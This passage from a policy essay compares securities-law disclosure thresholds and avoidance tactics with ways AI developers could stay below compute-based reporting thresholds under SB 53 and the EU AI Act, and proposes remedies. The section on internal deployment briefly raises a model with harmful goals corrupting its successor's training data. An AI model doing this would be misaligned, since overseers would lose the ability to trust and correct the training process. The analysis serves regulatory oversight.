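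Companies probably choose Rule 506 over Regulation A partly to save time and money. A company using Rule 506 can sell first and notify the SEC two weeks later, while a company using Regulation A has to wait for approval. Good figures on the difference in cost are scarce. Obelisk Tech Systems' *§ 553(e) Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) puts the cost of complying with Regulation A between about $575,000 and $1.9 million and argues that this pushes small companies toward Rule 506(c). Obelisk is a small company asking the SEC to relax the rules, so its estimate is weak evidence. But half of the companies that reported raising money under Regulation A raised $2.3 million or less, and even Obelisk's lowest figure would be at least a quarter of what they raised.

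Companies also keep their finances private under Rule 506, so the public, competitors and future employees learn almost nothing about them. But a venture capital fund that invests $20 million can demand accounts, forecasts and a seat on the board, and will probably learn more than it would from a prospectus.

Companies also try to avoid burdens other than disclosure documents. Neither version of Rule 506 requires such a document for accredited buyers. Rule 506(b) bans advertising, while 506(c) allows it but makes companies check that buyers are accredited. Companies raised almost 16 times as much under 506(b) as under 506(c). Many already know their investors and have no need to advertise, and others may prefer not to ask rich people for proof of their wealth.

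*Analysis of the Regulation A Market* (Huang 2025), by an SEC economist, counts 1,426 Regulation A offerings that SEC staff qualified between June 2015 and December 2024. Companies chose Tier 2 for 81 percent of them, even though it requires an audit and regular reports. The median Tier 2 offering sought only $10 million, so at least half would have fitted under Tier 1's $20 million ceiling, although some companies may have wanted Tier 2's higher ceiling so they could raise more within the year.

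Huang says the data can't show why companies prefer Tier 2, but mentions its exemption from state registration as a possible reason. The geography of the offerings fits that explanation, since the typical Regulation A company looked for investors nationwide, while half of Tier 1 offerings covered seven states or fewer. A company selling online would rather pay for one audit than deal with 50 state regulators. Companies will therefore accept a heavier disclosure duty if it replaces a requirement they dislike more. The FRONTIER Act would offer AI developers a similar exchange.

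A larger exempt offering can require fewer documents than a smaller one. Between $5 million and $75 million, a company that sells to the general public owes more documents as the amount grows, and every tier with mandatory documents has a ceiling. A company that raises $500 million from accredited investors may owe only the notice, under an exemption that has no ceiling. The SEC's justification is that the duty depends on whether the buyers need protection, and only partly on the size of the sale.

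That exemption may soon widen. In October 2026 the SEC published notices on new ways to become an accredited investor, including an exam and more professional qualifications, according to Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026). Each person who qualifies is another buyer to whom a company can sell without a disclosure document, though passing an exam is probably a better sign of financial knowledge than inheriting money.

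### Clusters at the crowdfunding limits

Crowdfunding is a natural place to look for offerings bunched just below a threshold, because it has several thresholds in a small range. A company seeking up to $124,000 can have its chief executive certify its accounts. An independent accountant must review the accounts if the company seeks more than that, and audit them if it seeks more than $618,000. A company using crowdfunding for the first time doesn't need an audit unless it seeks more than $1.235 million.

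Huang and Ivanov (2025), in *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act*, examined 8,492 offerings that companies began between May 2016 and December 2024. Almost all of these companies set a target, below which they would return the money, and a higher maximum. Huang and Ivanov sorted the maximums into $100,000 bands and found large clusters at $0.9 million to $1.1 million and at $4.9 million to $5 million, which match the legal ceiling before and after the SEC raised it in 2021. Smaller clusters at about $0.5 million and at $1.2 million to $1.3 million match the audit thresholds, which the SEC has adjusted for inflation.

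These clusters are weaker evidence than the studies of public float. Huang and Ivanov did not estimate how many offerings would have fallen in each band without the rules, and people like round numbers. A company might choose a maximum of $500,000 or $1 million without having heard of the audit requirement. The $1.235 million threshold isn't a round number, but the band around it includes $1.25 million. That band also includes amounts on both sides of the threshold, so the cluster there can't show that companies stopped just below it.

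Even a precise measurement would be weak evidence of what an audit costs, because a company loses so little by lowering its maximum. The median maximum was $800,000, but among companies that reported raising money, the median amount raised was $113,000. Suppose a company that has used crowdfunding before is choosing between maximums of $618,000 and $700,000, and the higher one requires an audit that costs $15,000 more than a review. If the company has a 10 percent chance of attracting the extra $82,000, the higher maximum brings in an extra $8,200 on average, so the company chooses the lower one. It would make the same choice if the audit cost $150,000. A company near a public float threshold, by contrast, has to borrow money or buy back shares to get below it.

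The cluster at the ceiling means something different from those at the audit thresholds, because a company can't cross the ceiling by paying for more documents. It has to stop there or use another exemption. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Raises Prospect Of $20 Million Crowdfunding Limit* (2026) reports that in October Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, asked whether the ceiling protects investors or only forces growing companies to raise money several times, with new legal and accounting costs each time. Participants in an SEC forum had recommended a $20 million ceiling, but the SEC has not formally proposed it.

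A stricter test would be possible in Europe. A company making a public offer in the European Union generally needs a prospectus, but small offers are exempt. Until June 2026 each country could set its own limit, between €1 million and €8 million over 12 months. The standard limit is now €12 million, though a country can choose €5 million instead. A researcher could compare offers of €4 million to €6 million in countries with different limits, which would separate the effect of the rule from companies' preference for round numbers. Huang and Ivanov's data cover only American offerings, so they don't show whether European companies bunch below these limits.

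### Splitting one offering into several

A company could avoid most of these conditions if it were allowed to split a large offering into small ones. Annual ceilings prevent the simplest form of splitting, since a company can't make four crowdfunding offerings of $5 million in a year. But ceilings don't help when a condition limits something other than the amount raised, or when a company switches between exemptions.

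The main defense is integration, which lets the SEC or a court treat offerings that a company calls separate as a single offering, which must then qualify for an exemption as a whole. Suppose a company sold shares under Rule 506(b) to 105 non-accredited people, in three batches of 35. If the batches were really one offering, the company had three times as many non-accredited buyers as the rule allows. It would lose the exemption for every sale, including those to accredited investors, and all the buyers could ask for their money back.

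It is hard to tell when two offerings are really one. From 1962 the SEC looked at five factors: whether the sales were part of a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, happened at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and served the same general purpose. Two lawyers could easily disagree about how these factors applied to the same company. Regulation D therefore offered certainty to companies that waited, since it generally treated offerings at least six months apart as separate.

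In March 2020 the SEC (2020) proposed a single rule for companies moving from one exemption to another, arguing that the existing mix of rules confused small companies and cost them money. The final rule, Rule 152, took effect a year later and cut the waiting period between offerings from six months to 30 days. Even within 30 days, a company can keep its offerings separate if it shows that each met the conditions of its own exemption.

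The SEC kept some protection against abuse. Under Rule 506(b), a company can sell to no more than 35 non-accredited buyers in any 90-day period, however many offerings it makes, so Juniper can't sell to a new group of 35 every month. It can still sell to a new group every 90 days, or about 140 people a year. Under the old rule, with six months between offerings, it could have reached about 70. Rule 152 also doesn't protect a plan whose purpose is to evade registration, even if each step technically complies with the rule.

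Shortening the wait helped honest companies, whose need for money can change quickly, but the SEC now relies more on proving a company's purpose, which is harder than counting the days between two sales. The same problem arises when AI developers divide up their work. The European Commission's rule that later training by the same company counts toward the same model is a kind of integration that applies regardless of motive.

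### A new set of tiers for crypto assets

On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed new exemptions for crypto assets, which are digital tokens recorded on a shared ledger such as a blockchain. A developer often sells tokens before the network that will use them exists, and buyers hope the developer's work will make the tokens more valuable. Such a sale can count as an investment contract, a type of security, even if the token itself is not a security. Once the developer has done what it promised, the token can trade outside securities law.

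The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) argues that the existing exemptions are poorly suited to these sales. A network needs many users, but Rule 506 mostly limits sales to accredited investors and restricts resale, and Regulation A excludes these contracts. The proposal would create three pathways.

| Pathway | Ceiling | Documents | SEC review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $5 million over four years | Short public notice; descriptive disclosures on a website | No |
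| Fundraising, Tier 1 | $20 million in 12 months | Offering statement with unaudited accounts; regular reports | Yes |
| Fundraising, Tier 2 | $75 million in 12 months | Offering statement with audited accounts; regular reports | Yes |

All three pathways require disclosures on the same ten topics, including the development plan, the security of the code, insiders' holdings and who can change the network. Each higher tier therefore builds on work the developer has already done for the one below. A developer using the startup pathway would update its disclosures once a year.

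The proposal would make the ceilings harder to avoid. It would count sales by a developer's affiliates as well as the developer's own, and include tokens given in exchange for testing or promotion as well as those sold for cash. The SEC would adjust the ceilings for inflation at least every five years. A developer and its affiliates could use the startup pathway only once for the same or a substantially similar token. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that this should stop them from repeating the pathway through successive four-year periods, related companies or slightly altered tokens. Someone would still have to decide whether two tokens are substantially similar, much as AI regulators must decide whether a modified model is new.

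The proposal has a notch at $5 million, above which financial statements, SEC review and regular reports would all be required at once. Developers may be able to avoid these requirements without raising less money, because the SEC says they could combine the startup pathway with another exemption, provided that the offerings don't count as one. A developer that wanted $8 million might sell $5 million of tokens to the public and raise the rest from accredited investors under Rule 506(c), without filing financial statements.

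The SEC doesn't expect the ceilings to constrain developers much, because past crypto offerings under Regulation D raised $11.2 million on average. This is far below $75 million but more than twice the startup limit, so quite a few developers might need to raise more than the startup pathway allows. Averages are also a poor guide to this market. Crypto token sales in 2016 and 2017 raised about $20 million on average, but the standard deviation was about $177 million, so a few were enormous. A developer raising more than $75 million would have to register or use an exemption such as Rule 506(c). Under such an exemption, the largest sales could require fewer documents than a $1 million sale under the startup pathway, as already happens with ordinary shares.

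Leaving the startup pathway is also fairly easy. Within four years, the developer must file a report on whether it has finished the promised work, and its duty to update the website then ends even if the work is unfinished. If it certifies that it has finished or permanently stopped, the token can cease to be subject to securities law. Davis Polk points out that the SEC could dispute the certification later and that traders cannot independently verify it. The public could comment until October 20, according to Mondaq's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026).

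### Counting shareholders

A company that has used only exempt offerings may still end up with thousands of shareholders, as employees exercise stock options and early investors sell shares to others. Congress addressed this in 1964 by adding section 12(g) to the Securities Exchange Act. For many years the section applied to any company with more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by at least 500 "holders of record". The company had to register the shares within 120 days of the end of its financial year and then publish annual and quarterly reports like any listed company.

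The rule gave some companies less reason to stay off the stock market, since they would have to reveal their accounts anyway. Google passed 500 holders in 2003 and would have had to publish its finances by the end of April 2004. It filed to sell shares to the public on April 29.

Congress used the number of shareholders as a rough measure of how much the public had at stake. The number is easy to check because a company keeps a list of its shareholders. But a holder of record is a name on that list, who may not be the person who put up the money. Under Rule 12g5-1, a company or partnership on the list generally counts as one holder however many people own it. If 300 investors put their money into a partnership that buys the shares, the company has one holder instead of the 300 it would have if they each bought shares directly.

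The SEC anticipated this and put an anti-circumvention clause in the same rule. If a company knows or has reason to know that investors hold shares in a particular form primarily to circumvent section 12(g), it must count the beneficial owners as the holders of record. The word "primarily" makes the clause hard to enforce, because investors also pool their money for ordinary reasons, such as sharing legal costs or meeting a minimum investment, and a vehicle set up for those reasons lowers the count too.

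### Facebook and Goldman Sachs

By 2010 Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and was still private. In 2008 SEC staff had agreed that it didn't have to register the restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares later) that it gave employees. This let Facebook reward a growing workforce without quickly reaching 500 holders.

On January 2, 2011, *The New York Times* reported that Goldman Sachs had invested $450 million in Facebook and that the Russian firm Digital Sky Technologies had invested another $50 million, in a deal that valued Facebook at $50 billion. Goldman also planned to let its wealthy clients invest up to $1.5 billion through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold an investment. Goldman would manage the vehicle, and only the vehicle would appear on Facebook's list of shareholders.

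The minimum investment was reportedly $2 million, so the vehicle could have had as many as 750 investors. If they had bought shares directly, they alone could have taken Facebook past 500 holders. Whether the anti-circumvention clause applied depended on why the vehicle existed. Goldman could argue that banks often use such vehicles to charge fees and to spare a company from dealing with hundreds of small shareholders. A critic could answer that Facebook had an obvious interest in keeping its number of holders down. Within days, newspapers reported that the deal had prompted the SEC to examine its rules on private companies' shares.

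On January 17 Goldman withdrew the offer to its American clients and limited it to clients abroad. It said that intense media coverage might be inconsistent with a private placement under US law, and that nobody had asked it to make the change. Rule 506 banned all advertising at the time, and heavy press coverage could make the sale look advertised. Sales to foreigners abroad fell under a separate exemption for offshore offerings.

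Goldman's stated problem was publicity, and moving the offering abroad solved it. Section 12(g) counts an American company's shareholders wherever they live, so the offering still needed the vehicle to keep the count down. Nobody tested in court whether the vehicle complied with the anti-circumvention clause, so it is unclear whether the clause influenced Goldman. American clients lost the chance to invest, and foreign clients could still buy the same shares without the public accounts that section 12(g) would have required.

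On January 21 Facebook announced that it had raised $1 billion from Goldman's foreign clients, in addition to the $500 million from Goldman and Digital Sky. It also said that it had expected to pass 500 shareholders during 2011 even without the deal, and would start publishing financial reports by the end of April 2012. By that account, the vehicle delayed Facebook's financial reporting little or not at all. Facebook filed to go public on February 1, 2012, and its shares began trading in May.

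On April 5, 2012, President Obama signed the JOBS Act, which raised the limit in section 12(g) from 500 holders to 2,000, or to 500 holders who are not accredited investors. Companies also no longer had to count employees who received shares under exempt compensation plans. The same law created Regulation Crowdfunding and led the SEC to allow advertising under Rule 506(c), so an offering as widely publicized as Goldman's could now go ahead in the United States if every buyer was accredited.

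Several large private companies, including Facebook, made the old limit look outdated, and 500 holders was arguably too few for an economy so much bigger than that of 1964. But Congress could instead have counted the people who actually owned the shares, which would have measured the public's stake better and made pooling useless as a way around the limit. It did not change how pooled vehicles were counted, and ordered a study of whether the SEC had the powers to enforce the anti-circumvention clause. In October 2012 SEC staff reported that the existing powers were adequate.

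A vehicle with 750 investors can therefore still count as one holder, which helps a company stay under a limit that is four times as high.

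## How AI developers can stay below a threshold

A developer counting training operations faces choices much like those of a company counting shareholders. It must decide whether to include the operations other models used to write training data or grade the model's answers, and those used to train versions it threw away. American legislators have mostly left these choices to the developer, so a company near 10^26 operations can sometimes bring its count below the threshold without changing its model.

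### What belongs in the total

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body of large AI companies, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't count a lower-precision calculation as only half an operation. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

The Forum would exclude recomputation from the count. Chips often run short of memory during training, so developers have them discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The exclusion is reasonable because the repeated work doesn't make the model more capable, but it can involve many operations. A developer that recomputes everything adds roughly two operations to the usual six per parameter per token. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula could therefore reach about 1.07 × 10^26 if every operation is counted.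 A statute with a threshold of 10^26 operations should specify whether recomputation counts, which SB 53 doesn't do.

The Forum would also exclude discarded versions of a model, because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final one. The accounting paper that criticized exclusions like the EU's describes the Forum's advice as a source of loopholes and the Forum as representing industry interests. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give the critics an argument, because they count private synthetic data even if the developer discards it. Training three versions of a model and keeping the best is much the same as generating 100 examples and training on the best ten.

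Suppose a developer called Larch trains a model using 6 × 10^25 operations, then makes three copies and continues training each on a different mixture of data. It tests all three, keeps the best and improves it with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Operations | Forum's advice | Counting rejected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared first stage | 6.0 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Further training of the copy Larch keeps | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
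| Further training of the two copies it rejects | 3.0 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Total | | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.17 × 10^26 |

Larch's model is 13 percent below California's threshold without the rejected copies and 17 percent above it with them. The statute counts the original training run and later changes to the model, but doesn't specify whether the rejected copies were part of that run. Larch could therefore follow the Forum's advice in good faith and publish nothing.

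Counting everything Larch tried would also be a mistake. Developers abandon runs because chips fail or ideas don't work, so the total would measure the research budget more than the model. A narrower rule would count a rejected copy only if it branched off from the released model's own training and the developer chose between them by comparing results. This rule would put Larch above the threshold but exclude a run that crashed in its first week.

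Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research service, suggest a more general principle, that a developer should count all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the model it deploys, unless a written criterion allows it to leave something out. As worded, this wouldn't include Larch's rejected copies. Its advantage is that a new training technique would count from the start, so a developer couldn't gain from inventing one that legislators hadn't heard of.

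Compute thresholds are harder to apply when models help to train other models. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with staff from Google DeepMind, reports that generating synthetic data for a model called phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its main training, an unusually high share. The developers of another model, Kimi K2, used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers may also generate millions of answers to train a reward model, which scores another model's work during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used for reward models, and SB 53 mentions neither.

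Some in the industry want the EU to exclude synthetic data from the compute count, arguing that developers rarely train the final model on everything they generate. But discarded examples already count under the EU's rule, and they should, because the developer used them to find the ones it kept. The same reasoning supports counting reward models, which developers build only to improve the model they release.

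*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposed ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a published relationship between compute and error, in which raising compute by 14.4 percent lowers a model's error by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from chance. At the time, most fine-tuning used less than 1 percent of the original compute, so the exemption would have spared thousands of small firms.

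The 15 percent rule now looks too generous. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI used less than 10 percent more training compute to turn GPT-4o into o1, which works through problems at length before answering. Scores on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, partly because o1 computes for longer when it answers. Under the rule, none of that extra training would have counted. California's rule, which includes all later training by the same developer, is safer and no harder to follow.

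A developer might also divide a product into several models. The Forum would count models together only if the developer had trained them jointly at some stage. A company could therefore train a programming model and a biology model with 9 × 10^25 operations each, and send each customer's question to the right one. Customers would see what looked like a single product, and its training would total 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but neither model would need a report. Legislators could prevent this by adding up the training operations of all the models in a product, except those that only filter dangerous requests.

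### Small models with large teachers

Distillation can give a small "student" model much of a larger "teacher" model's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes a later experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. In other experiments, distillation cut compute by a factor of ten or more. Most of these models were small, so the savings may differ for frontier models.

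The most obvious loophole is to keep a large model in-house and use it to teach a smaller one. Suppose a developer trains the teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and the student with 5 × 10^25, and sells only the student. Under SB 53, the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, so it needs a framework if its revenue is high enough. But it does not have to publish a transparency report on either model, because it never deployed the teacher and the student is below the threshold.

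A developer can also stay below a threshold for ordinary business reasons. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, and Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. An outsider can't tell whether a developer distilled a model to save money or to avoid reporting.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* offers two remedies. One would extend the duties to any student whose teacher is above the threshold. This is easy to apply, but a developer would owe a full report on a tiny phone model if a frontier model had taught it. The other would divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, which exempts the tiny model but also covers students whose teachers weren't frontier models. It would work better to combine the two and require a report if the teacher took more than 10^26 operations to train and the student more than 10^25. The student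 in the example would then need a report, but the phone model wouldn't.

Neither remedy works well when another developer owns the teacher model, because the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train it. The law would need a default, such as treating a rival's flagship model as above the threshold unless there was good evidence that it wasn't.

The EU counts a distilled model's compute differently in its two tiers. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that the compute used to train the original model counts towards the distilled model's total when testing whether it is a general-purpose model. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission leaves out the original model's training compute. A model distilled from a huge one may therefore enter the lower tier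 automatically but stay out of the upper tier, unless the Commission designates it as belonging there.

### Computing more at the moment of use

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it. The model can work through a problem for longer before it answers, or write many answers and choose the best, and none of that work counts as training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on a request can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, and that in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut.

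On the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used 1,000 times as much compute on each answer. The model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 operations per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 1,000 times as much compute per answer, a billion answers would take 10^26 operations, as much as the training run the developer avoided. A popular chatbot can give a billion answers within days, so a company with many customers would lose money by avoiding the threshold this way.

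A criminal doesn't need a billion answers, though. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, each of these expensive answers would cost about 7 cents in computing, and someone planning a cyberattack would gladly pay for a few thousand. The cost therefore discourages most companies from avoiding the threshold this way, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes converting unusually heavy use of a model into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. The conversion is rough and varies by task, and a developer that publishes a model's files can't control how long other people run it. Testing the model at the highest setting that users can reach would be more direct. The tests could also include tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that can improve a model's results without further training.

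Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers seemed to be running out of good training data and turning to other methods, and that this shift could undermine nearly every major frontier AI law. Developers have since trained models above 10^26 operations, so the size of the training run still matters. But a regulator who looks only at training will miss some of the improvement in models.

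### Dividing the work between companies

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine affiliates' revenue to stop a company from hiding revenue in a subsidiary. It is harder to cover independent companies that share a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company did that much training, so it is unclear whether either is a frontier developer under SB 53.

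SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had a similar gap. It covered a fine-tuned model only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25. The best solution is to make whoever releases a model count all the compute used to create it, including compute used by earlier developers. The European Commission does this when a provider builds on existing parameters or merges several models, although its one-third rule leaves a gap for smaller modifications.

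A joint venture could keep a laboratory below California's $500 million revenue threshold even if its owners earn billions. If two large companies each own half of the laboratory, both may be able to deny that they control it, and neither company's revenue would then count. Counting the revenue of any owner with a stake above, for example, 25 percent would prevent this, but it would also count the revenue of some investors who have no say in how the laboratory works.

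### Previews and internal use

Developers often release a model to selected customers first, or call an early version a preview. Calling a release a preview makes no difference under SB 53, but the law doesn't count access for testing as deployment, so a company could try to describe 1,000 customers as testers. Legislators could limit this exemption to a fixed number of testers and a fixed number of weeks, and end it as soon as anyone pays for access.

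In 2025, Google explained a delay in publishing a model card by calling the release experimental. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March and published the card about three weeks later. Google told reporters that it had already tested the model for safety and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge it had made the year before. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. SB 53 would have required a report on the day of the March release if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

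OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate one. OpenAI used "frontier" to mean roughly "among our most capable models", whereas SB 53 defines the term only by compute.

No law required these documents in the spring of 2025, so the disputes concerned voluntary promises. The disputes are better evidence of how companies might interpret an unclear duty than of companies avoiding a legal threshold. The Midas Project's 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came after SB 53 took effect, but it concerned missing safeguards rather than a missing report.

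A company can delay a public report longest by not releasing the model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own AI research. A model with access to a company's training systems could corrupt the data used to train its successor if it had harmful goals or an attacker had compromised it. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and signatories of the EU's Code must describe how they use a model internally, but neither set of rules specifies in detail what to include.

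Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report, among other things, how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and how the company has tested its safeguards. Developers would also report benchmark results for each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Rivals could learn about a new training run from such reports, so the sensitive parts would go to regulators or auditors. A deadline would also keep developers from postponing a report to officials indefinitely by keeping a model in-house. The report could be due 90 days after staff began using the model for research, or at release if that came sooner.

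### Looking for a cluster

A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would be the most direct sign that developers limit training compute to stay under the thresholds. Epoch AI has the best-known public compute estimates, but the published counts based on them are too coarse to reveal one. CSIS counted fewer models above 10^25 operations in May 2026 than Sexton had reported for June 2025. The number of models ever trained above that level can't fall, so the two counts must have used different criteria.

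The counts show far fewer models above 10^26 operations than between 10^25 and 10^26, but that isn't a sign of avoidance. In December 2024, before any of the state laws, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26. A federal reporting rule with the same 10^26 threshold was already in force, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the cost of training above 10^26 is a simpler explanation for the gap.

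A complete list of estimates would probably not reveal a cluster either. Suppose an outsider can estimate a model's compute to within a factor of two. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations could then appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. If ten developers had stopped 10 percent short of the threshold, the estimates for their models would be scattered on both sides of it. Epoch AI calls some of its estimates speculative. It also leaves out synthetic data and other supporting work, so its totals can differ from the legal ones even when its information is right. The studies of public float had less of this problem because companies reported the figure themselves.

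A developer may also use less training compute for a new model for reasons other than avoiding a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. A more likely explanation than threshold avoidance is that training models to reason was adding more ability per operation than making the main training run larger, so OpenAI could get a better model with less compute.

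The timing also makes it unlikely that OpenAI was avoiding a threshold. President Trump had revoked the federal order with the 10^26 threshold in January, and Governor Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until September, after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI also published a system card when it released the model, so it didn't avoid disclosure.

Outsiders know little about how much compute was used to train the models of 2026. The report that California requires from developers doesn't have to include the total. The European Commission receives an estimate for each model above 10^25, but its public list will show only which models are in the upper tier. Developers had already become secretive in 2025, when Erben and colleagues found that, among several companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods. Outsiders can roughly estimate compute from a model's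 test scores and the size of the company's data centers, but the estimate would be too high if the company used a more efficient training method.

Regulators could learn more if they had the legal power to request information. Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's size, and explain any large difference. Cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer had used. Regulators would ask further questions about any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. Some of these models would just be efficient, but regulators would have good reason to know about them too.

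### Keeping compute as a first filter

Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for keeping compute thresholds, partly because testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless models. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposes using compute only to decide which models to test, and basing any restrictions on the results. It also considers it unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That is a fair answer to worries about false reporting, but many of the methods described above don't involve lying.

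Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but accepts that counting compute has practical advantages, and it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most on compute. It objects that the compute regulators count may account for a shrinking share of a model's capability. In 2025 it reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Companies would run out of chips if that pace continued, but even a brief period of such growth can make a counting rule out of date.

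Regularly revising the threshold would help with part of this problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which is probably more than officials can examine closely. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to monitor the leading models or every model with a particular dangerous capability.

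Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would be harder for developers to stay just below such a threshold, because it would depend on their rivals' plans. For the same reason, an honest developer might start a training run without knowing which duties will apply when it ends. Fixing the threshold for each run on the day it begins would solve most of that problem.

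Legislators could add an anti-avoidance clause like the one in the SEC's rule on counting shareholders. A developer would have to count any compute it moved or relabeled mainly to stay below the threshold. The clause would work against steps with no other plausible purpose, such as publishing a synthetic dataset the day before a notice was due. It would do little about distillation, because a developer can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run.

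A capability trigger directly addresses distillation and efficient training. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this test. Transformer calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge" but says it may be necessary because the industry changes so fast. The weakness of this and other capability tests is that a developer can't be sure of the result in advance.

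Legislators could limit that uncertainty by using the benchmarks only for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Smaller models would stay exempt, and larger ones would be covered without a test. The developer of a model in between would run a few cheap, standard benchmarks, and would owe the same report as the developer of a larger model if its scores matched those of larger models. Officials would have to replace the benchmarks as models approached perfect scores. A developer could deliberately score low, but it would lose sales if customers also used those benchmarks to compare models.

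## Moving offshore

A developer that can't or won't stay below a threshold may instead try to get out of the law's reach. When companies talk about "leaving" a jurisdiction, they can mean three different things. A company can move its headquarters or place of incorporation. It can stay where it is but move an activity abroad, such as selling its shares or training its models. Or it can withdraw its product, so that nobody in the jurisdiction can buy or use it.

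Whether a move works depends on what triggers the rule.

| Move | Rule based on the company's home | Rule based on where an activity takes place | Market-access trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate the company | Escapes | Still covered | Still covered |
| Relocate the activity | Still covered | Escapes | Still covered |
| Withdraw the product | Still covered | Still covered | Escapes |

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for large training runs. It covered American companies and people in the United States, so a foreign developer could have sold a model to Americans without reporting anything. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to developers that offer models in the EU or California, wherever the developers are based. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin and kept its Californian customers would owe California the same documents. Under the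 AI Act, a provider that trained its model in a country with looser copyright rules should still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

One part of SB 53, its whistleblower protections, probably does depend on location. These protections are in California's labor code, which mainly protects people who work in the state, so a company might weaken them by moving its safety staff to Nevada.

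Withdrawing the product is the only reliable way to avoid a market-access trigger, but the company then loses all its customers in that market. A developer that makes $1 million a year from Californians might accept that loss to save $5 million on documents, but one that makes $400 million a year there wouldn't.

### Foreign listings after Sarbanes-Oxley

A foreign company that lists its shares on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq must register with the SEC and file regular reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also applied to these companies, though the SEC gave them extra time to comply with section 404 on internal controls. A foreign company could avoid the act by listing elsewhere, so its choice of exchange gives some idea of whether an American listing was still worth the cost.

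Stricter rules can also make a listing more attractive. Many foreign companies have a controlling shareholder, who may be able to enrich himself at the other owners' expense if the law at home is weak. Outside investors know this, so they pay less for the shares. By listing in the United States, the controlling shareholder submits to rules that make such behavior harder, and the company can raise money on better terms. Economists call this bonding. Sarbanes-Oxley raised the cost of an American listing, but it may also have made the commitment more convincing.

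Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, tested the net effect by comparing American exchanges with London's, which were open to the same companies but not subject to the act. They collected 1,503 foreign listings by companies from 82 countries between June 1995 and June 2006, 976 in the United States and 527 in Britain. They then modeled each company's choice using its size, industry, home country and other characteristics, and conditions on each exchange, and checked whether the choice changed after the act.

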